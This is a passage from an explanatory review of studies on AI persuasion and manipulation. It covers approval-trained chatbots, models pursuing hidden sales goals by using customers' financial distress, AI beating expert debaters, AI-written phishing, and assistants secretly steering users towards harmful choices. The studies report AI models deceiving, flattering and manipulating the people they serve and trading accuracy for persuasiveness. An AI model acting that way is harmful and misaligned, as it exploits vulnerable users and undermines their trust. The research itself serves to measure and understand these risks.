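Sharma and colleagues also tested a rating model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts designed to invite potentially harmful replies, selecting the replies it rated highest made little difference to how often they were potentially harmful. Rewarding users' approval directly may therefore be more dangerous than using the ratings developers usually rely on. Paid raters are also harder to target individually, because a chatbot normally has no information about the person who will rate it.

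Meta has tried training a chatbot on approval from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users leave on about 0.1% of messages. They used its predictions as a reward when training the chatbot, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions in live use. The version with the most weight on Love got 28% more hearts than the version with none, but its helpfulness score fell by 16% and its safety score also fell.

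The chatbot became more cheerful and started saying goodbye for no reason, with the proportion of replies containing "bye" rising from 0.72% to 2.8%. Messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often left one at the end of a pleasant chat. Ending conversations early doesn't hold users' attention, so this was much less worrying than the behaviour Williams and colleagues found. But the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where some users are likely to be lonely. Han and colleagues did not report results for vulnerable users separately, so their averages could have hidden the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues describe.

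Experiments with newer models have had mixed results. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that feedback from a simulated population with only 10% biased users was enough to make a small model somewhat more deceptive. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied misbehaviour that emerges when models compete for audiences. But *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that training in the company's favour did not significantly increase deception, while training for honesty reduced it. Its training experiments were small and covered only a few models, so they could have missed a modest increase.

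Many newer models will use a customer's weakness without special training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a sales goal that customers couldn't see. In one example, an airline customer who was very short of money asked a model whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to get the customer to take the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

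Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's choice, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. The basic instruction mentioned only the sale, not these weaknesses. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the company's choice in no more than 2.1% of replies under any version of the instructions. Developers can evidently build a model that does not follow such direct instructions. But Jiang and colleagues did not retrain it on users' approval, the training that made Williams and colleagues' previously well-behaved chatbot misbehave.

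## Experiments that pit AI against skilled human persuaders

To find out whether a chatbot can exploit people better than a person can, researchers have to give both the same task and the same kind of listener. In early contests, AI and skilled humans performed about equally well. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, showed 4,955 Americans short messages about vaccine mandates, deportations and rigged elections. Messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4 did about as well as those written by professional political consultants, and better on some issues. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. It won 51.2% of them and came sixth of the 21 competitors.

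*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. AI was more persuasive than every group of people it was tested against.

### The human opponents

In the first three experiments, volunteers on Prolific, a website for paid research, rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A computer randomly assigned each volunteer a human or an AI persuader, and nobody told them which they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. If the comparison group's final ratings averaged 50 and those of volunteers who chatted with an AI persuader averaged 60, the AI persuader's effect would be 10 percentage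 points.

The researchers used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They told each model to persuade by supplying information, which earlier research had found to be the most effective strategy.

They also sought out skilled human opponents. After testing 132 ordinary Prolific workers, they brought in 87 top performers from a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people had held 9,475 conversations. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies by vote and had three weeks' notice. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had each typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

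Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus averaging just over £8 per conversation, based on how persuasive they were compared with AI.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
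| Elite debaters | £30 | About 8 hours' research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | A week's notice of the policies | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's own effect was therefore about 13 points. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. AI was also the most persuasive on all ten policies.

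The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, despite having had hundreds of times as many conversations. They may have been at a disadvantage because canvassers are used to talking rather than typing. But the result suggests that long practice at persuasion doesn't necessarily make someone much more persuasive, which fits the poor predictions of Broockman's political practitioners.

Persuaders within each group differed little. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the standard deviation at about 0.7 points, so roughly 95% of persuaders would fall within 1.4 points of their group's average. The best individual estimate, for one of the debaters, was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's score in the same experiments. To allow for luck, the analysis moved each person's estimate towards the group average, which makes people look more alike. Even without that adjustment, only three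 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, when chance could have produced about 16.

With only about 18 conversations per debater, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences in persuasiveness, but it should have revealed anyone several times as persuasive as their peers. Nobody stood out in these short text conversations with strangers. This is some evidence against the claim that the best exploiters succeed because they understand people best, since a persuader with rare insight should do noticeably better than others with the same preparation.

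### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

Board game players have improved by studying programs that beat them. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a similar chance to learn from the AI, in two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise on the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written in their place.

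The debaters came back writing 19% more words per message and making 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The gap between them and the AI narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 compares the debaters with the AI in their own experiment, while the 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

In the same experiment, the researchers also tested the AI with slower, shorter replies. Normally it replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restricted AI took 92 seconds and wrote 55 words. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

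This tie may slightly overstate the slowed AI's persuasiveness, because its conversations went on longer. Multiplying words per message by the number of exchanges gives about 350 words per conversation for the slowed AI and 280 for the coached debaters. At full speed, the AI wrote about 1,900 words, nearly seven times as many as the debaters, and its effect was about 40% larger.

The AI's lead still matters in practice, because nobody outside an experiment would want to slow it down. However, the rules also slowed the humans. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop them from using AI-written text, and the persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Workers in scam compounds paste in scripted dialogue, so they would probably be at less of a disadvantage than the debaters were.

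### Information rather than insight

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by giving more information in each conversation. Using an automated system to count checkable factual claims, they found that the AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found that the full-speed AI was not significantly more persuasive than people.

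The accuracy of the claims added little. When the researchers counted only accurate claims, the figure fell from 89% to 75%, so inaccurate claims seem to have helped persuade people too.

The listeners' ratings also support this explanation. On a 100-point scale, people who talked to the slowed AI rated it about 12 points lower than the full-speed version for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. They rated it only about 7 points lower for making them feel understood, and found it more human-like.

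Attention to the individual listener didn't seem to help the human persuaders. In 71% of conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those where they relied on facts.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters had added about 1.6 claims per conversation. If that was a 54% increase, they were making only about 4.6, while the slowed AI made about 12 and only tied with them. When the researchers included the slowed AI in their analysis, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, though this could be chance (p = 0.07). So the debaters may have been slightly more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose better claims or answered what the listener had just said, and the AI may have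 won by making more claims.

The experiment is also a poor test of whether AI can read individual weaknesses, because the researchers told every model to rely on information. An AI told to look for a listener's insecurities might do better or worse. The results do show that an AI doesn't need to look for insecurities to beat a world-class debater.

An AI may not need to understand the conversation very well either. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), language models often swayed participants and the audience in a debate, but couldn't show that they understood the deeper structure of a dialogue when researchers asked them about it. This resembles the practical skill of the program that steered people between two buttons. However, a model that can't explain a skill may still have the understanding behind it, and later models might answer the questions better.

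### Whether trust in false claims is an exploited weakness

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, listeners were very bad at noticing when persuaders made things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or invented things. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

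Ignorance could explain this, since nobody knows enough about ten areas of policy to catch every mistake. But listeners who couldn't judge the claims could have ignored them, and they changed their minds instead. Someone who hears 37 claims in 14 minutes has less than half a minute for each, and probably assumes that a speaker with so many specific facts must know the subject. That assumption, like obeying a man in police uniform, is usually sensible, because most people find it hard to invent detailed evidence on the spot. But it is a weakness when the speaker can invent evidence easily, and almost everyone seems to share it.

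It is less clear that the AI exploited this weakness at the listeners' expense. A persuader who makes 37 true claims relies on the same trust and may leave the listener better informed. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A dishonest seller could exploit the same trust, for example by giving a buyer many invented figures about an investment.

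A developer might also create the problem by accident. If true and false claims are equally persuasive, a program rewarded for changing people's minds will get the same reward for either. Inventing a claim is easier than finding a true one that makes the same point, so the program could well become less accurate as it became more persuasive.

### Arguing for the wrong answer

Researchers have used quizzes to measure how easily a persuader can mislead people, because quiz questions have correct answers and policy opinions don't. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a ten-question quiz and earn money for correct answers. Most chatted with a persuader about each question. The persuader had to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, chosen at random. The human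 persuaders were ordinary Prolific workers, but they earned money whenever the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the human persuaders, especially when arguing for something false. It got people to choose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for humans. For right answers, the figures were 88.6% and 85.1%. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. That fell to 62.4% when a person was misleading them and to 55.1% when Claude was.

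The advantage depended on the model. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was not significantly more persuasive than people overall or when it argued for the truth. It was better than people at deception, with 34.7% compliance against their 28.2% on similar questions. However, the human figures came from the first experiment, so the comparison is less reliable.

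Claude's lead also shrank as the quiz went on. It began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point per question, which would leave it about four points ahead by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. People who remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it became less likely to follow its advice afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

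People seem to learn to distrust an unreliable AI, but perhaps only if they can notice its errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five questions about subjects such as physics and probability with an AI. For some students, the AI argued for the wrong answer every time. On the last question, it argued for the wrong answer with every student, and the students had begun about 95% sure of the right one.

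| AI's record on the first four questions | Gave way on the last question, with no feedback | Gave way on the last question, after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 38% | 67% |
| Always wrong | 48% | 21% |

Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation became much more wary of the AI that had always been wrong. Those who received no feedback trusted it at least as much as the one that had always been right (48% against 38%, a difference that could be chance). They evidently doubted particular arguments, because in the earlier conversations the AI persuaded them considerably more when it argued for true answers than for false ones. But they didn't conclude that they should trust the AI less.

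Liu's quiz takers may have learned more because their questions were easier. They got about 70% right when working alone, while students who tried Jones's questions in advance got only 47%. People answering Jones's questions would therefore have had less chance of recognising a bad argument.

Both results matter for scams because scammers control much of the feedback their victims receive. Honest feedback would protect people from bad advice, but scammers arrange an early win that gives victims another reason to trust them.

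In a final experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human persuaders, who were other Prolific participants. In 83% of cases, GPT-5 got listeners to settle on the answer it was arguing for, compared with 65% for the human persuaders. Afterwards, 94% of GPT-5's listeners correctly said it was an AI, so it hadn't needed to pass as human.

On the last question of that experiment, the human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. GPT-5's lead was therefore more than twice as large for falsehoods, as Claude's had been in Liu's quiz, although in Jones's experiment this could be due to chance. The humans did worst, at 26%, when they had to argue for a false answer they had rejected earlier. An experienced con artist would presumably be much better at saying things they didn't believe,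 so these contests may exaggerate AI's lead over people who deceive for a living.

### Confidence and flattery as other explanations

The amount of information may not be the only reason for AI's success in the quizzes. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words such as "completely" and "definitely" than people did, and that this partly accounted for its advantage. The length of its messages did not help explain the advantage once they had allowed for wording. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI used fewer of these words than the human persuaders, and allowing for the difference did not reduce its lead. Confident wording may matter more in a quiz, where the listener mainly wants to know whether the other person is sure.

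Jones and colleagues found no relation between the number of messages in a conversation and the persuader's success. Flattery in the persuader's opening message was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of success, equivalent to a rise from a 50% chance to about 71%. The researchers used another AI model to label the flattery. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

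This is weaker evidence against the information explanation than it may seem, because the number of messages is a poor measure of information. GPT-5 sent about as many messages as the human persuaders did, but its messages were about four times as long. In another of Jones's experiments, the AI changed people's answers 42% of the time when it argued its case and 17% when it only stated an answer, so something in the conversation besides the answer itself clearly mattered.

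None of these explanations requires AI to have much insight into individuals. Most people like compliments and trust confident speakers, and a persuader can use either tendency without learning what sets the listener apart.

### When listeners had to hand over money

Hackenburg and colleagues used real donations in their fourth experiment because someone who changes their opinion in a survey may still be unwilling to give money. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

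The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, but listeners also found it more empathetic than the canvassers. Listeners rated the AI higher on everything the researchers asked about, so some of those ratings may reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

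AI did worse when more was at stake than part of an unexpected pound. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting people to make late loan payments. Switching to human callers after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

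Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Better than Human?* that AI callers were worse at getting borrowers to make promises that felt binding. People may find it easier to break their word to a machine, which would give human con artists an advantage as long as their victims can tell humans from machines. The AI callers were also old technology by 2026. The result was reported in 2024, so they must have been older than any of the models that beat the debaters.

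Sales experiments have had mixed results too. According to *Selling in the Wild* (2026), the best of 15 models in one test by Su and colleagues did as well in Chinese as junior-to-intermediate salespeople, but not as well as experts. In *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025), an AI caller was competitive with people on the routine parts of a call but worse at complex persuasion. Selling is closer to a scammer's work than debating policy is, and AI's record in selling is less impressive.

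Yet *Selling in the Wild* also describes a field experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019) in which chatbots sold loan renewals as effectively as proficient workers, long before the current generation of language models. Those customers did not know they were dealing with a chatbot. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start, purchases fell by more than 79%. In Jones's experiment, by contrast, almost everyone recognised the AI and most people followed its advice anyway. People may have become more used to AI since 2019, or they may be more careful about a loan than about a physics question.

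### How much remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from all four experiments to answer the same questions again. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

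The AI retained 14% of its effect on opinions, compared with 5% for the human persuaders. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade quickly, so if the AI had merely overwhelmed its audience with text, its effect should have faded faster than the humans' did. It faded more slowly, which is some evidence that the audience took in at least part of what the AI told them.

A political campaign that talked to each voter once, six months before an election, would gain very little, because most of the persuasive effect would have faded by the vote. The fading wouldn't matter to a scammer, who needs the victim's trust only until the money arrives. It might not matter to a company whose chatbot talks to the same people every day either, though researchers have yet to test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

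### A week of friendly messages

Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed workers from the scam compounds, ran the experiment that comes closest to an actual scam. They had volunteers exchange text messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

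Of the 22 people who finished the experiment, 46% installed the app the AI recommended and 18% installed the one the human partner recommended. They reported trusting the AI more, particularly in emotional matters. One called it "a very good listener, interested in everything I had to say". Participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages.

The AI seems to have won by paying attention to the volunteers. The number of facts it gave can't explain the result, because the conversations were about the volunteers' lives and feelings. It could still have won by giving more attention, since a program can show interest in someone's day for as long as they want to talk, while a person gets bored or has other work to do. The human partners did this as part of their ordinary jobs at a university.

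They were also beginners, with six hours of training over two days. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of experience and that many are desperate because they work under threat. The experiment therefore shows that AI can win more trust than briefly trained amateurs. These amateurs might be comparable to new workers at a compound, who also start with a script and little experience, but not to the senior operators who take the money.

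The percentages represent only about ten volunteers against four, and another ten people had left the study before the end. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app from the AI and a puzzle from the human, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. Installing either app was free and harmless, and someone who would do that to please a friend might still refuse to send the friend $10,000.

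### The missing test against practised manipulators

No published experiment seems to have compared AI with practised manipulators, such as con artists or senior scam operators. Gressel and colleagues say they could not ethically include real scammers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the people they tested.

The nearest substitutes are security experts who write deceptive emails to test people's defences. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent such emails to 101 volunteers who had agreed to join a study but did not know what it was testing. AI-written and expert-written emails each persuaded 54% of recipients to click a link, compared with 12% for ordinary spam.

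With only about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on each 54% is around 20 points either way, so one side could have been much better than the other. The experts matched the AI's 54% with the same email for everyone in their group, while the AI tailored its emails to each person.

The security company Hoxhunt has run a much longer contest between AI and its professional testers. SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows* reports that AI improved by 55% between 2023 and early 2025 and overtook the testers. The click rates in Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) give a different impression.

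| Date | Clicks on AI's emails | Clicks on experts' emails | AI compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 31% worse |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 9% worse |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | 24% better |

The 55% appears to be the swing from AI doing 31% worse than the experts to doing 24% better. But AI's click rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023, and AI overtook the experts because their click rate had almost halved. Recipients may have become harder to fool, in which case AI did well to keep its click rate nearly steady, or the experts' emails may have got worse. We can't tell which from the click rates alone, and Hoxhunt has an interest in the more alarming interpretation because it sells training against such emails.

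Clicking on a link takes a second, so an email test measures persuasion at a stage like the opening message of a romance scam. It doesn't test the months of conversation or the final request for money, where scam compounds rely on their most skilled people.

A better experiment would be difficult but possible. Researchers could ask performers like Paul Wilson, or reformed fraudsters, to compete with AI for money that participants had earned during the study, and then give the money back. They would need to include both skilled manipulators and beginners to measure how much skill matters, as well as whether AI has it. They would also have to let the humans work as they normally do, with scripts to paste from and perhaps a telephone.

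Scam compounds could make the comparison more easily, because their managers already know how much money each worker brings in. A manager who gave some targets to an AI and others to a senior operator would soon find out which earned more.

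## Experiments on tailored messages and on chatbots told to manipulate

Senior scam operators adapt to the person they are talking to. The AI that beat champion debaters seems to have needed to adapt less, since it won mainly by supplying more information. It might do even better if it knew something about each listener, so several research teams have given chatbots personal details and measured the effect on persuasion.

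### GPT-4 with six facts about its opponent

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people in the United States debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after a debate of about ten minutes.

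GPT-4 with personal details raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2%, compared with human opponents without them. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% of people, or 81% more people than humans did. If 30% of people end up agreeing with a human opponent, the odds are 30/70, or about 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives about 0.78, or 44% of people. If only 10% agree with the human, the same increase in odds brings the figure to 17%.

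The researchers also reported that GPT-4, when given personal details, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. That figure excludes ties, which are likely to be common on a five-point scale. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* repeated the figure without mentioning that it leaves out ties. In a simpler analysis, the average difference was 0.36 points on the scale.

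Some researchers have also credited the whole increase to tailoring. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data. But that figure comes from a comparison with humans, so it combines the effects of tailoring and of using GPT-4 at all. When Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with and without personal data, the odds were 48.7% higher with the data, and the margin of error ran from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. They originally called this difference statistically significant, but withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) after finding a calculation error (p = 0.07, not 0.04).

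The details didn't help the human debaters either. Their odds were 15.7% lower with the details than without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But these were ordinary participants, and a con artist might have made better use of the same facts.

### Tailoring compared with size, training and instructions

A much larger experiment could detect smaller effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The team, partly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tried three ways of tailoring. They put the person's initial rating and written reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on earlier conversations along with facts such as age and party, or used a second model to pick the replies most likely to persuade that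 person. Tailoring added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point.

| Change | Comparison | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring | No personal information | 0.4 |
| Larger model | A model trained with a tenth of the computing power | 1.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply, openly available models | The same models without it | 2.3 |
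| Picking the most persuasive reply, commercial models | The same models without it | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |

The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This optimising system, which learned from real people's changes of opinion, raised the effect of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9. That made the small model at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o.

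The method added only 0.6 points to the commercial models, hardly more than tailoring did. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help much. Yet two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because of further training by OpenAI. Outsiders couldn't examine that training, and it is uncertain which part of it made the difference.

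Two established psychological approaches did worse than simply telling the model to persuade. One was to appeal to the listener's moral values, and the other was to use the sympathetic style of conversation that campaigners call deep canvassing. Of the eight instructions tested, the one to give facts worked best.

Making the models more persuasive also made them somewhat less accurate. Picking the most persuasive reply increased the share of inaccurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the openly available models. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of everything tested had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

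The false claims may have been a by-product. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

Salvi and colleagues' results are consistent with a gain from tailoring as small as the one in this experiment. Tailoring may also have mattered more in their debates, because they told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. An AI that can't make many arguments has more to gain from choosing the right one.

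### When personal details are useful

Demographic facts are a poor substitute for what a con artist learns about a mark. Paul Wilson could not have learned from the Las Vegas driver's age and education why the man was unwilling to hand over his keys. Knowing that someone is a 60-year-old graduate gives little indication of whether they are lonely, in debt or too proud to admit a mistake.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to a different kind of person from the recipient consistently did worse than generic ones. Jones and Bergen note that studies using psychological information, such as personality, have found effects of tailoring more often than those using demographics, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that the type of information is the reason.

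Poor information can't fully explain the small effect in the British experiment, because one method gave the model people's own reasons for their opinions. More likely, a chatbot that starts without this information soon learns it from the conversation. Once the listener objects that a policy would cost too much, any competent model will talk about cost. These experiments therefore measure the value of having information in advance, and probably understate how much an AI gains overall from adapting to people.

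Advance knowledge did help in an experiment on investment. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three drug company shares, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned. For half of the participants, it framed the same evidence to suit their demographics and values. Of these, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and the tailoring roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's choice.

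The researchers also had the AI match its manner of speaking to the participant's personality, but found no reliable effect on the rankings. Tailoring may have worked here because a person's circumstances and values bear directly on which financial risks they should take. The shares were also about equally good, so participants had little reason to stick to their first choice.

Participants whose AI used their demographics and values felt more influenced, but they didn't rate it as more trustworthy, likeable or correct. A company that checked only its users' ratings would miss the change in users' decisions.

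### Memory and bodily signals

Chatbots increasingly have access to more personal information than a short questionnaire provides. According to CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), AI companies are building tools that remember details about users from their conversations, search histories and social media feeds. Someone who has discussed a divorce with a chatbot for months may have told it more than most romance scammers learn about their victims.

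*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of chatbot memory. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's received no information about them.

People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but neither memory nor profiles affected how close they felt. At the end, participants judged the chatbot's suggestions for new uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. Neither kind of tailoring made people accept more of the impossible suggestions. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this was one of many comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance.

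Memory may matter more for what people reveal. By the researchers' count, personal disclosures rose faster in the memory group than in the group without tailoring, although participants didn't report being more open. Each disclosure could help an exploiter with the next attempt.

Both tailored chatbots initially made people less willing to take advice. The instructions to be personal may have put people off. Memory can't explain the effect in the memory group, because the chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day.

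The chatbot in this experiment gave advice and had no hidden aim, so the results show that memory alone doesn't quickly create attachment, but not what a manipulator could do with it. Five conversations are also far fewer than a romance scammer has in two months.

A chatbot could also tailor its replies to a person's current state. In Wei, Qu and colleagues' *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets talked to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the headset sent measurements of their heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot. In the first two conversations, before participants knew about the measurements being sent, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had them. Across all conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of those with measurements and 26% of those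 without.

These effects are large, but the measurements may not have caused them. The researchers also told the chatbot to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and they removed those instructions along with the measurements. With both in place, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more statements. A fairer control would give the chatbot the same instructions with somebody else's heart rate. If it did just as well, the instructions would be the cause.

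### Assistants with a hidden aim

Most of the chatbots described so far argued openly for a position. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested assistants that worked against the people they seemed to be helping. Their 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might be cheap but require an expensive subscription, or be available only for pre-order from a seller with few reviews.

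Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten messages with an assistant based on GPT-4o, and rated the options again. A neutral assistant tried to help. A manipulative one had instructions to steer participants secretly towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of established tactics such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

| Assistant | Shifted to a harmful option, purchases | Shifted to a harmful option, emotional problems |
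|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases (35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the plain manipulative one), but the pattern is the same. The list of tactics did not lead more people to choose badly, though it seemed to make people's ratings change more for purchases and less for emotional problems.

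The tactics may also have made the manipulation easier to notice. For purchases, 28.9% of people who talked to the assistant with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% for the plain manipulative assistant and none for the neutral one. The researchers hadn't asked about hidden motives, so more people may have been suspicious without saying so.

The experiment shows only that a written list added little to what the model could already do, not that psychological knowledge is useless to a manipulator. The "plain" assistant also had the participant's personality test scores, along with instructions to work out their beliefs and emotions and to consider the weaknesses that went with their personality. GPT-4o had presumably learned about guilt and flattery from its training text. The experiment can't show whether the personality scores helped, because even the neutral assistant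 had them.

The stakes were also imaginary. Participants were choosing an unnamed tracker for a fictional customer, so they may have seen little reason to question the assistant's advice.

### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind tested its model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented health supplements. One version of Gemini had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone. Another had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

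The table gives the percentage of people starting on the other side who switched, and the percentage of all participants who then gave up or risked some of a small bonus. The percentages follow from the researchers' published odds ratios and numbers of people.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to use tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
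| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

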